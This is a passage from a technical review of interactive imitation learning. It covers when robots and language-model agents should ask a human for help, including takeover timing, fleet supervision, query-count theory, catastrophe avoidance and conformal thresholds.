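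People also tend to take over late. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and usually intervened when progress had stalled. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that many corrections came near the end of the task, when little remained to learn from. Showing operators what the robot is about to do may help. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, the operator wore a headset that displayed the robot's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds. With five correction episodes per condition, a diffusion policy's average success rate was 70.3% with the new method and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For a vision-language-action model, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. The new method also trained the policy to prefer the correction over its own rejected plan, so timing doesn't explain the whole difference. But policies trained on the early corrections made about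 a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, as we would expect if late takeovers teach robots to recover from mistakes they haven't made.

### What counts as equal effort

In ThriftyDAgger's ring experiment, the expert performed 2.4 times as many actions under ThriftyDAgger as under HG-DAgger, so the effect of better timing was hard to separate from the effect of more data. Matching the expert's effort across methods rules out more data as the explanation, but the result depends on how effort is measured. *TimelyDAgger* matches the number of expert actions kept for training, and Heo and colleagues match seconds of human control. Neither measure includes the time a person spends watching the robot, and omitting it favours expert-gated methods.

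Cai and colleagues do count the steps the expert spends watching. In their driving test, a budget of 2,000 steps gave HG-DAgger only about 900 expert actions, because its expert spent the other steps observing, while AIM received about 1,900. The comparison is fair if the expert could have done other work instead of watching. It doesn't show that AIM's requests came at better moments than HG-DAgger's takeovers, since AIM's learner had about twice as many expert actions to learn from.

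Matching actions also leaves out the delay each time control switches. A gate that hands over control later will often need more takeovers to fill the same budget, because each takeover leaves the expert less of the task to finish. Discarded work also adds to the expert's actual effort. *TimelyDAgger* keeps only successful expert recordings, and Heo and colleagues leave rejected corrections out of the budget. They also collected only one set of corrections per method and task, so even with equal control time, one gate's corrections may by chance have covered more instructive failures than another's.

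## Studies of one person supervising many machines

Most of the experiments so far paired one expert with one robot. They can't measure how much a learner-gated rule helps when the expert has other work to do, or show what happens when two robots need help at once.

### Three robots and a memory game

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with ten people, some of whom knew nothing about robotics. Each person supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task and played a card-matching memory game when no robot needed help. When a chime sounded, the person had to leave the game and take control. If several robots needed help, the person helped them in the order their requests arrived.

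Each participant used four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each. They played no game under HG-DAgger, because they had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in. The robots used a policy trained by behavior cloning on 30 demonstrations. The table gives averages per person.

| | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Expert actions | Steps each robot spent waiting | Pairs found |
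|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198.0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234.1 | 38.4 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 219.5 | 37.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179.4 | 25.8 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger had the best result in every column. Its expert also did less work than the experts under the other methods, unlike in the earlier ring experiment. Takeovers lasted about as long as under LazyDAgger (23 actions against 22), so the improvement probably came from better timing. Shorter waits can't explain much of it, since they saved each robot only 11 steps out of 350.

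Under HG-DAgger, participants gave the robots their full attention but completed little more than half as many tasks as under ThriftyDAgger. The robots took more actions on their own under HG-DAgger (834 against 793), so idle robots don't explain the difference. More likely, people failed to notice when a robot was stuck. They watched the robots on videos in a side pane, so a better display might have helped.

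The game scores seem to depend more on free time than on the number of interruptions. Subtracting the time people spent controlling robots from the session length leaves about 165 seconds for the game under SafeDAgger, 194 under LazyDAgger and 260 under ThriftyDAgger. In that time, people found 6.4, 6.5 and 7.6 pairs per minute, respectively. The rates under SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger were almost the same, even though SafeDAgger had twice as many takeovers.

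However, the interruptions annoyed participants. After trying all four methods, they rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5. Both ratings were higher for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger than for the other two methods, which had similar scores. Some participants felt that SafeDAgger's robots repeatedly asked for help in very similar states.

Ten people were enough to detect the large difference in completed tasks. Even if we analyze the results as though different people had used each method, the 95% interval for ThriftyDAgger's lead over LazyDAgger is about 2.4 to 5.8 tasks. The corresponding interval for waiting time includes zero. The 350 steps took only 10 to 13 minutes, which is too short to show whether people get tired or start ignoring the chime. The study also tested only one task, with one choice of thresholds for each method.

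In one study, participants had to stop playing a game whenever a chime signaled a request, so the study couldn't show whether they would have judged each request worth the interruption. *PATO* (2022), which tested an assistive policy for collecting robot data, let participants decide how to divide their time between the robot and a side task.

### Choosing which robot to help

A queue in order of arrival may be good enough for three robots. In a fleet of 100, a robot that is slightly unsure could hold up one that has fallen over. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, therefore give every robot a priority score based on its state and the policy that all the robots share. At each time step, a program assigns people to robots as follows:

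1. A person stays with the current robot for a minimum time, and for longer if that robot still has high priority.
2. Each free person goes to the robot with the highest score among those without help.
3. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The best of the scoring rules, C.U.R., gives priority to robots that can't continue, for example because they have fallen or dropped an object, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, and then to those at high risk of getting stuck. Early in training, the rule ignores stuck robots so that people can spend their time on demonstrations instead of resetting robots that would soon fail again.

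To compare such rules, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort as

(M / N) × R / (1 + H),

where M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, R is the total reward (here the number of completed tasks) and H is the total time people spend helping. In the experiments, H is in hundreds of time steps. If 10 people spend 20,000 steps helping 100 robots complete 800 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 800 / 201, or about 0.4. If 20 people shared the same 20,000 steps, it would be 0.8, although the total labour would be the same. The measure therefore reflects the effort per person, and like the formula for supervisor burden, it leaves out time spent watching.

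In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of other methods. It also completed the most tasks in all three environments, which involved a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a robot hand. The supervisors were trained policies rather than people.

The learned policies differed less. Hoque and colleagues tested them for another 10,000 steps in which supervisors only reset stuck robots. On the two-legged robot, C.U.R.'s policy completed 771 tasks, compared with 746 for a policy trained with randomly assigned help. On the hand, random assignment did better, with 7,360 tasks against 6,033 for C.U.R. and 4,296 for a fleet version of ThriftyDAgger. Random assignment used about as much human time during training as C.U.R. Much of C.U.R.'s advantage during training may therefore have come from getting stuck robots moving again rather than from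 choosing more instructive moments to demonstrate.

With both kinds of walking robot, adding supervisors helped only up to a point. Fifty achieved about as much as 25, and the return on effort was highest with 10. A single supervisor spent all their time on resets because the robots fell faster than one person could stand them back up.

Hoque and colleagues also had two people supervise four real robot arms that pushed cubes to target positions. C.U.R. did best on every measure, but the margin was small and there were only three trials. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is less useful with human experts, who may choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes.

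The simulations assume that people can switch between robots and understand each new situation instantly. If switching took time, the best minimum takeover length would probably be longer than the five steps used here. *IIFL* (2023) relaxes another assumption, that all supervisors would act the same way.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the need to switch by dividing the supervision of twelve real robots between two people. One person stays on the floor, watches the robots, resets them and presses a key when one needs help. The other stays at the remote controls and carries out the takeovers. A model trained on the first person's key presses can also trigger a takeover. The robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks. The main controlled comparisons tested the selection of training data, so they don't show how much dividing the work contributed. Watching the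 robots still took up much of one person's time.

### When several agents have questions for one person

Language-model agents can compete for a person's time in the same way. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a batch of tasks, each with its own agent and one missing requirement. For example, an agent choosing a supplier may not have been told the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, the agent can search old records for the answer or do a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, then keep working or searching while it waits. If the agent finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question.

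The person is available in each period with probability a, and answers at most one question. A central program coordinates the agents to minimise the expected total of four costs:

- w for each period in which a task remains unfinished
- c for each search
- κ for each question sent, which represents the interruption
- η for each answer, which represents the person's time

Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

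q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. Suppose an agent has sent its question, has no other work left, and the person is away. Another search is worthwhile if

q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

The left side is the chance of success multiplied by what success would save, which is the cost of an answer and an average wait of 1/a periods.

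Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can make an agent ask sooner. If the agent still has to calculate prices, it can send its question now and do the calculations while it waits, whereas searching first would delay them. An agent with nothing else to do loses less by searching. In one example, adding one unit of other work raises the chance from 50% to 75% that the person has to answer.

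An agent that can withdraw its questions may also ask more of them, because it can keep searching after it asks. In the same example, this option raises the chance of a human answer from 50% to 75% but lowers the expected total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's time.

### Why the other tasks matter

ThriftyDAgger's gate looks at one robot at a time, and even Fleet-DAgger scores each robot separately before ranking them. Wang and colleagues show that no such score can always put questions in the best order. Their example has three tasks whose agents have no other work:

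- Task A is urgent (w = 4), and a search has a 75% chance of finding the answer.
- Task B is less urgent (w = 1), and a search has a 10% chance.
- Task C is the least urgent (w = 0.5), and only the person can supply the answer.

With only A and B, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. Once C joins them, the person should answer B first (7.36 compared with 7.65), because A's agent can search in the meantime, and if it succeeds, the person is free for C. A score based on each task alone would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it would give the wrong order in one of them.

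Adding a third task rarely reverses the order of the other two. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, it did so in 2.0% of cases, and it changed which question the person should answer first in 0.8%. The other tasks more often affect whether an agent should search or ask.

Finding the best plan for a large batch takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues approximate it with what they call the Pairwise Coordination Policy. A program first calculates Vᵢ, the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ, the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share one. It then estimates the cost of the whole batch as

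Σ Vᵢ + Σ (Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of tasks. Each term in that sum is the extra cost of sharing the person. For instance, if two agents can only wait, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average. The extra cost is 2. In each period, the policy chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus the estimated cost of what follows. When no search can succeed any more, its total cost is at most twice the minimum.

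In 864 simulated batches of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was 0.07% above that of the best possible plan. The figure was 31% for always asking and 43% for searching once before asking. A version of the policy that ignored the extra cost of sharing averaged only 1.2% above the best plan, although its worst case was 21%. So with few agents, most of the benefit comes from weighing each agent's own costs and the person's availability. Coordination matters more in larger batches, as the policy's saving over the version that ignored sharing rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

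A simple adjustment, underestimating the person's availability, might recover some of that saving. In a test with four tasks, the uncoordinated version cost 1.5% more than the best plan when it used the correct availability, but only 0.5% more when it underestimated availability by 0.2. By assuming the person was busier than in reality, the agents left more of the person's time for one another.

### A procurement test with a scripted person

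Wang and colleagues also had the language model gpt-6.1-sol carry out purchasing tasks in batches of four. In each task, the agent extracted quotes, calculated costs and chose the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time. The delivery time limit was missing, and a search returned six documents that might contain it. A script supplied the correct limit whenever an agent's question reached the front of the queue. The table gives average costs over ten batches per setting.

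| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Same, ignoring other agents | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The last row shows most clearly why other agents matter. A first search has a 24% chance of success, and success saves a lone agent 0.5 for the answer plus an average of 4 for the wait. The expected saving is 0.24 × 4.5, or 1.08, which is too little to justify the search. If a second agent is also waiting for the person, a successful search can save that agent about 4 as well. The expected saving then rises to 0.24 × 8.5, or 2.04, which makes the search worthwhile. A threshold based only on the first agent's chance of success can't distinguish the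 two cases, because that chance is the same in both.

In this setting, the pairwise policy saved an average of 11% per batch compared with the version that ignored other agents. The standard deviation was 27 percentage points, so ten batches alone would be weak evidence. But the model predicts a saving of 9%, and the agents made no mistakes that would undermine that prediction.

That perfect record also limits what the test shows about real agents. The coordinating policy was given both the fact that a requirement was missing and the probability that a search would find it, so the agents never had to detect a blocker or decide whether to ask. They only had to identify the limit when it appeared in documents that Wang and colleagues had designed to have a clear answer.

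Real people also answer questions less predictably than the script. They may answer several in one sitting, which the model doesn't allow. *Calm Agent* (2026) notes that grouping requests reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent decision. People also overlook questions. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents, most of whom ran two to four sessions at once. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, and sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. In a second study, 16 developers used a tool that helped them plan the work and highlighted agents that needed attention. They completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at peak, but they did not feel significantly more in control.

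## Proofs about how often a learner must ask

An experiment shows how often a learner asked for help on one task, but a proof can show how the number of requests grows as the learner keeps working and how far the learner's performance will fall short of the expert's.

In these proofs, a query is a request for the expert's action in the current state. Regret is the learner's total shortfall compared with the expert over T steps. Most of the results show that a total, such as regret or the number of queries, is sublinear, meaning its average per step tends to zero as T grows. For example, a learner that makes √T queries asks at 0.1% of steps in a million-step run and at 0.01% in a run of 100 million. The proofs leave out the switching delay, so ten scattered queries count the same as ten in a row.

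### Asking when the expert's preference is unclear

In selective sampling, a learner faces one case after another, chooses an action for each, and decides whether to ask the expert for the answer. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for this problem and extends it to imitation. The expert is noisy, and when there are two actions, it picks the second in case x with probability (1 + f\*(x))/2, where f\*(x) lies between −1 and 1. The sign of f\*(x) gives the preferred action, and its size, called the margin, measures how firm the preference is. For example, an expert who brakes 95% of the time has a margin of 0.9. The learner tries to match the preferred action.

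The learner starts with a set of candidate functions that includes f\*. It fits an estimate f to the answers so far and computes Δ(x), the largest gap at x between f and any candidate that fits those answers about as well. It makes a query if

|f(x)| ≤ Δ(x).

Suppose f(x) is 0.3. If Δ(x) is 0.5, the true value could be −0.2, so the expert might prefer the other action. If Δ(x) is 0.2, the true value lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the expert's answer wouldn't change the learner's choice.

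For any margin ε, let T_ε be the number of steps at which the expert's margin is at most ε. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ εT_ε + r/ε

queries ≤ T_ε + rd/ε².

Here r is an upper limit on the total squared error of the estimates. For a finite set of candidates, r grows with the logarithm of their number. The eluder dimension, d, is roughly how many cases in a row can still surprise a learner whose estimate fits all the earlier ones. For linear functions, d is about the number of input features.

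The proof shows that f\* almost certainly remains among the candidates that fit. If the learner doesn't ask, its estimate must therefore have the same sign as f\*, so it chooses the preferred action and adds no regret. If it asks, a wrong choice at a margin below ε adds at most ε of regret. A wrong choice at a larger margin means the estimate was off by more than ε, and the limit on squared error keeps the total regret from such mistakes below about r/ε. The eluder dimension limits how often the candidates can disagree enough to trigger a query.

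If the expert's margin always exceeds ε, both bounds grow with T only through logarithms. Halving ε doubles the regret bound and quadruples the query bound. Some dependence on surprise is unavoidable, because Sekhari and colleagues construct a set of √T candidates for which any learner that makes fewer than √T queries has regret of at least √T on some problem.

Their imitation algorithm applies the test at each of the H steps in a run, and the bounds sum similar terms over the steps and multiply the total by H. Here T_ε counts only low-margin states on the path that the expert's preferred actions would have followed. A driver may be confident in ordinary traffic but unsure in an emergency that he or she would never have caused, and that uncertainty does not increase T_ε. In a cart-pole balancing experiment, the algorithm matched learners that queried constantly while making far fewer queries.

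Sekhari and colleagues also consider an expert who reveals only whether the learner's choice matched theirs. With K actions and no low-margin states, the query bound rises from rd/ε² to about Kr³d²/ε². If K is 2, r is 5 and d is 10, the new bound is 500 times the original. These are upper limits, so the real difference may be smaller, but they fit the earlier point that a yes or no carries less training signal than a label. Letting the learner ask about two actions at a time lowers the bound to K times the original.

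### Asking when plausible experts disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider a learner whose environment never restarts, like a self-driving car that nobody will replace after a crash. Both the environment and the expert may respond to the whole history. The learner works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of models of the expert and gives each a prior weight.
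2. Whenever the expert acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
3. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of the model itself and all those above it.
4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the expert with whatever probability is left.

Suppose two models remain, one giving two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other giving them 0.6 and 0.4. The learner takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If the first model is correct, the expert's answers raise the actions' total probabilities to 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87 and 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. After enough answers, the learner drops the second model and chooses the actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, without asking.

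If both models gave each of two actions a probability of 0.5, this learner would never ask, whereas Sekhari and colleagues' learner would always ask, because the margin is zero. Cohen and colleagues want the learner to reproduce the expert's mixture of actions, so randomness in the expert is no reason to ask.

The learner is cautious in that, as long as the true model remains on the list, it never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the expert would. When the expert's answers are counted too, the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the expert's, where θ is the chance of asking, so an action that the expert would never take keeps a probability of zero. In the example, the second action reaches this limit, since its total probability of 0.13 is 1.3 times the expert's 0.1.

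Let w be the true model's prior weight and A the number of actions. The true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α should be far smaller than w. The bound on queries is

E[Σθ³] ≤ Aα⁻³(24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over all steps. The learner may go on asking forever, but the expected number of queries grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the share of steps with a query must tend to zero. The proof shows that a weighted mixture of the leading models converges on the truth, and that any model with a large enough share of the mixture must converge too. If the learner saw the expert act at every step, this argument would limit the sum of θ². The cube appears because the learner sees an answer only with probability θ.

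Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event stays unlikely if it would have been unlikely enough with the expert in control throughout. Their bound falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer. With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.05 and 100 steps, it drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the expert is below about 10⁻⁹²⁰. The factor of 1 + θ per step gives a much tighter limit over these 100 steps, because it multiplies the probability by at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Neither limit is informative for an accident that has a one-in-a-million probability under the expert.

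The results of a simulated example are more encouraging. The expert recommended restaurants to three fussy clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star. The learner had about half a million models of the expert. Over 32,768 steps, it made an average of 487 queries, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation at only three-eighths of the steps, so the learner asked at about 4% of those steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result. If all the models start with equal weight, it limits the sum of θ³ only to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of this length.

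### When a mistake cannot be undone

Most learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from an early mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop this assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They multiply the chances of avoiding a catastrophe at each step to get the chance of avoiding one altogether. With a 0.1% risk per step, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 0.005%. A low average risk is therefore not enough, and the total extra risk compared with the expert has to tend to zero.

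The learner never observes these risks and learns only from the expert's actions. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can transfer what it learns between similar inputs. If the learner copies what the expert did for another input, the extra risk is at most k times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this assumption, a learner that rarely queries the expert can't guarantee safety. For any learner whose number of queries grows sublinearly, there are problems where the expert is perfectly safe but the learner's chance of catastrophe tends to 1. The proof divides the inputs, numbers from 0 to 1, into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous at its centre, so the learner can't use a query in one section to infer which action is safe in the next.

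Suppose k is 1 and the learner makes 1,000 queries in a million steps, with 10,000 sections. It never queries in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each with an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

Asking rarely can be safe if the expert's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Plaut and colleagues need it to be finite, and the inputs must not be too concentrated in a small region. The coin-toss problem has no such limit, because more sections allow more combinations. Their algorithm has two parts:

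- A standard learning method proposes an action. It gives more weight to policies that correctly predicted the expert's earlier answers, and occasionally makes a random query to keep the weights up to date.
- The learner finds the most similar earlier input for which the expert took the proposed action. If that input is too far away, the learner asks and does what the expert says.

The first part limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the risk of each. With the right distance threshold, the total extra risk tends to zero and the number of queries is sublinear. This familiarity test is stricter than ThriftyDAgger's novelty test in one respect, because a state close to many demonstrations can still trigger a query if the expert did something else in all of them.

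*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that must also earn reward in an environment that never resets. A learner can't guarantee high reward there without help, because it can't tell an untried action that leads to high reward forever from one that leads to low reward forever. The proof divides the learner's shortfall in reward into the part due to reaching worse states than the expert and the part due to choosing worse actions once there. The total is at most T + 1 times the bound on extra risk, so the average shortfall per step tends to zero if that bound does.

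The guarantee takes many steps to become useful. If an input consists of n numbers, the bound on queries over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound allows queries on 3% of a million steps when n is 1, 53% when n is 10, and 93% when n is 100. With n = 10, the permitted query rate wouldn't fall to 1% until about 10⁴⁴ steps. It falls slowly because the learner begins with no data and may have to cover the whole input space with queries. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of recorded demonstrations could greatly improve the bounds.

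### Whether the learner needs to ask at all

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge a basic argument for interaction, that cloning errors grow with the square of the length of a run. They consider cloning with log loss, which penalises the policy by −log p when it gives the expert's action probability p. Let n be the number of demonstrated runs, N the number of candidate policies and R the largest possible total reward. If the candidates include the expert's policy, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability 1 − δ the cloned policy's loss is at most

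8R log(2N/δ)/n.

The length of a run, H, doesn't appear in the bound. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, a total reward between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.085, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, the maximum total reward R equals H, and the bound grows in proportion to H rather than H².

The proof uses the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. This chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The learner's behavior in unfamiliar states doesn't affect the proof, which assumes the worst case, that any run with a disagreement loses the whole reward, R. The older proof multiplied the average error per step by the length of the run, which overstates the chance of a disagreement if the errors are concentrated in a few runs.

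Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of 1. On this problem, no method, interactive or not, can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than H/n. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs didn't significantly increase the cloned policy's loss. The loss did increase on a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

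Sekhari and colleagues prove that a learner may need about 2^H demonstrations if the expert is noisy and can't be queried. This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result because the two papers set different goals. Foster and colleagues want the learner to match the noisy expert's performance, while Sekhari and colleagues want it to match a policy that always takes the expert's preferred action. Noisy demonstrations seldom follow that policy for long. An expert who picks the preferred action 62.5% of the time would pick it at every step of a 20-step run only about once in 12,000 runs.

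In their comparison, Foster and colleagues treat a demonstrated run and a fully labelled run as the same amount of data. Li and Zhang (2024) reply in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* by counting labelled states instead. Their version of DAgger lets the learner complete a run and then asks for the expert's action in one randomly chosen state. After m labels, its loss is at most about uH log N/m, where u is the extra loss from a single mistake if the expert then takes over, as in DAgger's original bound. If an interactive label takes C times as much work as an action in a recorded demonstration, the bound for cloning with the same total work is about RH log N/(Cm). The interactive guarantee is therefore better if C is much smaller than R/u.

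If R is 100 and u is 2, C must be well below 50. With a switching delay of 30 actions, an isolated label takes about as long as 31 recorded actions, so little of the advantage remains. Li and Zhang acknowledge that a short takeover may require less effort per state than separate labels, but leave that case to future work. In tests on four simulated robots, their method often needed about half as many labelled states as cloning, though the reduction was smaller on the easier tasks.

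Interaction can also help a learner that is too simple to copy the expert exactly. Suppose the expert's first move follows a complicated pattern, but its second move can easily correct any first move. Foster and colleagues show that DAgger can ignore the pattern and learn the correction, while cloning has to learn the pattern. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a general method in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. Their learner only needs to be able to represent the value of each action, meaning the total reward if the expert takes over afterwards. These values may be much simpler than the expert's choices if the expert chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions. They prove that, without further assumptions, no method can match their method's guarantee from recorded demonstrations alone.

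In their experiments, the learner's network was often narrower than the expert's. Their method outperformed both cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner was much smaller. This is relevant when a small model learns from a larger one, but the bound on queries grows by a factor of 32 if the runs become twice as long and the maximum reward stays fixed. For some learners that can't represent the expert, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that an efficient method using only demonstrations is unlikely to avoid errors that grow with the length of the run. The paper leaves open whether queries would help.

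Cloning is harder when actions are continuous. A learner that predicts a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly, so at least one disagreement is almost certain and Foster and colleagues' argument no longer helps. If the system doubles every deviation at each step, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that no method without interaction can avoid such exponential growth in general if the system may be unstable. Cloning can avoid it if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough.

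### What the proofs assume about the expert

The main results on when to ask all assume that one of the learner's candidate models matches the true expert. Suppose a driver takes a different road on Fridays, but none of the models includes the day of the week. After enough answers, the models could all give one road an 80% chance and the other 20%. Cohen and colleagues' learner would then pick a road at random each day and never ask. It would never discover the mistake, because it updates its models only when the expert acts. Cohen and colleagues also offer no general way to estimate w, which users need to choose α.

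Plaut and colleagues' learner also has to measure correctly how similar two inputs are. An X-ray that shows a 3 mm spot looks much like one that shows a 3.1 mm spot, but the learner has to treat them as different if the medical risk jumps at 3 mm. The 2025 paper compares this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

The expert must also answer every query immediately. Many of the queries in Plaut and colleagues' algorithms are random, and if the expert misses one, the learner only loses a chance to improve. But if the expert misses a query about an unfamiliar input, the learner has to act alone where the proof gives no useful limit on the risk. This problem doesn't arise if the agent can safely wait for an answer, which a moving car can't do.

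The expert's competence matters because the safety guarantees compare the learner with the expert, so a learner that is almost as safe as a careless supervisor satisfies them. Sekhari and colleagues allow the expert to make mistakes, but they require the expert's most frequent choice to be right. Cohen and colleagues' result on unlikely events also requires the expert to behave the same way whether the expert or the learner took the earlier actions. A supervisor who becomes less attentive or loses practice as the learner improves violates this condition.

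Finally, most of the algorithms need too much computation for realistic problems. The algorithm in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's paper keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the class. For a million steps, one-dimensional inputs and a VC dimension of 10, the standard construction can require about 10⁵⁶ policies. Robot learners use far fewer; ThriftyDAgger, for example, uses five networks. These may choose similar actions in a state where other policies that fit the data equally well would choose different ones, so the guarantees don't apply to ThriftyDAgger's requests.

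## Language-model planners with calibrated thresholds for asking

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a weaker guarantee than these proofs but works for ordinary neural networks. It needs only a set of examples with known answers to turn almost any model score into a threshold with a known error rate.

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person what to do. With their method, KnowNo, the robot asks a question in plain language instead of handing over its controls. The user sets a maximum failure rate, rather than a limit on how often the robot may ask for help, as in ThriftyDAgger.

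### From scores to a question

KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and lists four different next steps, A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then picks a letter, and the program records the probability it gives to each one. Comparing letters avoids a bias against plans that take more words to describe.
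3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses the right one or stops the robot. If the right answer is E, the person supplies the missing step.

Suppose someone asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The model gives a probability of 0.62 to the plastic bowl, 0.27 to the metal bowl, 0.08 to a third plan, and 0.03 to the last two options combined. Both bowls are above the cut-off of 0.25, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the first three probabilities were 0.62, 0.20 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl would be above the cut-off, and the robot would act. A rule based only on the top score would lead to the same decision in both cases.

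### Why the guarantee holds

To set the cut-off, someone collects N example tasks of the kind the robot will face and marks the right option in each. The error score of an example is

s = 1 − (the model's probability for the right option).

Let ε be the share of tasks in which the robot may fail. The program sorts the N scores and finds the k-th smallest, q, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The cut-off is 1 − q. The guarantee follows in three steps:

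- The right option in a new task also has an error score. Nobody knows it yet, but if the new task comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking.
- The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.
- If it is, the right option's probability is at least 1 − q, so the option survives the cut-off. The robot then either carries it out or shows it to the person, who picks it.

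With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, k is 341, and 341/401 is just over 85%. If the 341st score is 0.75, the cut-off is 0.25, as in the microwave example. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. A poor model gives the right options low probabilities, which lowers the cut-off, so more options remain and the planner asks more often.

The 85% success rate is also an average over possible sets of examples, and an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too high. Ren and colleagues correct for this by setting a higher target. To be 99% sure of an 85% success rate with 400 examples, the target has to be about 89%.

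Tasks with several steps need a cut-off calibrated on whole tasks, because each step depends on the ones before. If each step kept the right option 85% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step task would succeed only 44% of the time. Ren and colleagues give each example task a single score, based on the lowest probability the right option received at any step. If that probability reaches the cut-off, the robot keeps the right option at every step, so the 85% applies to the whole task. The proof still holds under drift, because the robot follows the correct path until the first step at which the right option is missing.

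### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots that planned with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. In one task, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which the model hadn't been given. In the other, a mobile robot followed ambiguous requests in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that added options in order of probability until their total probability reached a chosen level. They tuned that level to match KnowNo's planning success.

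| | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
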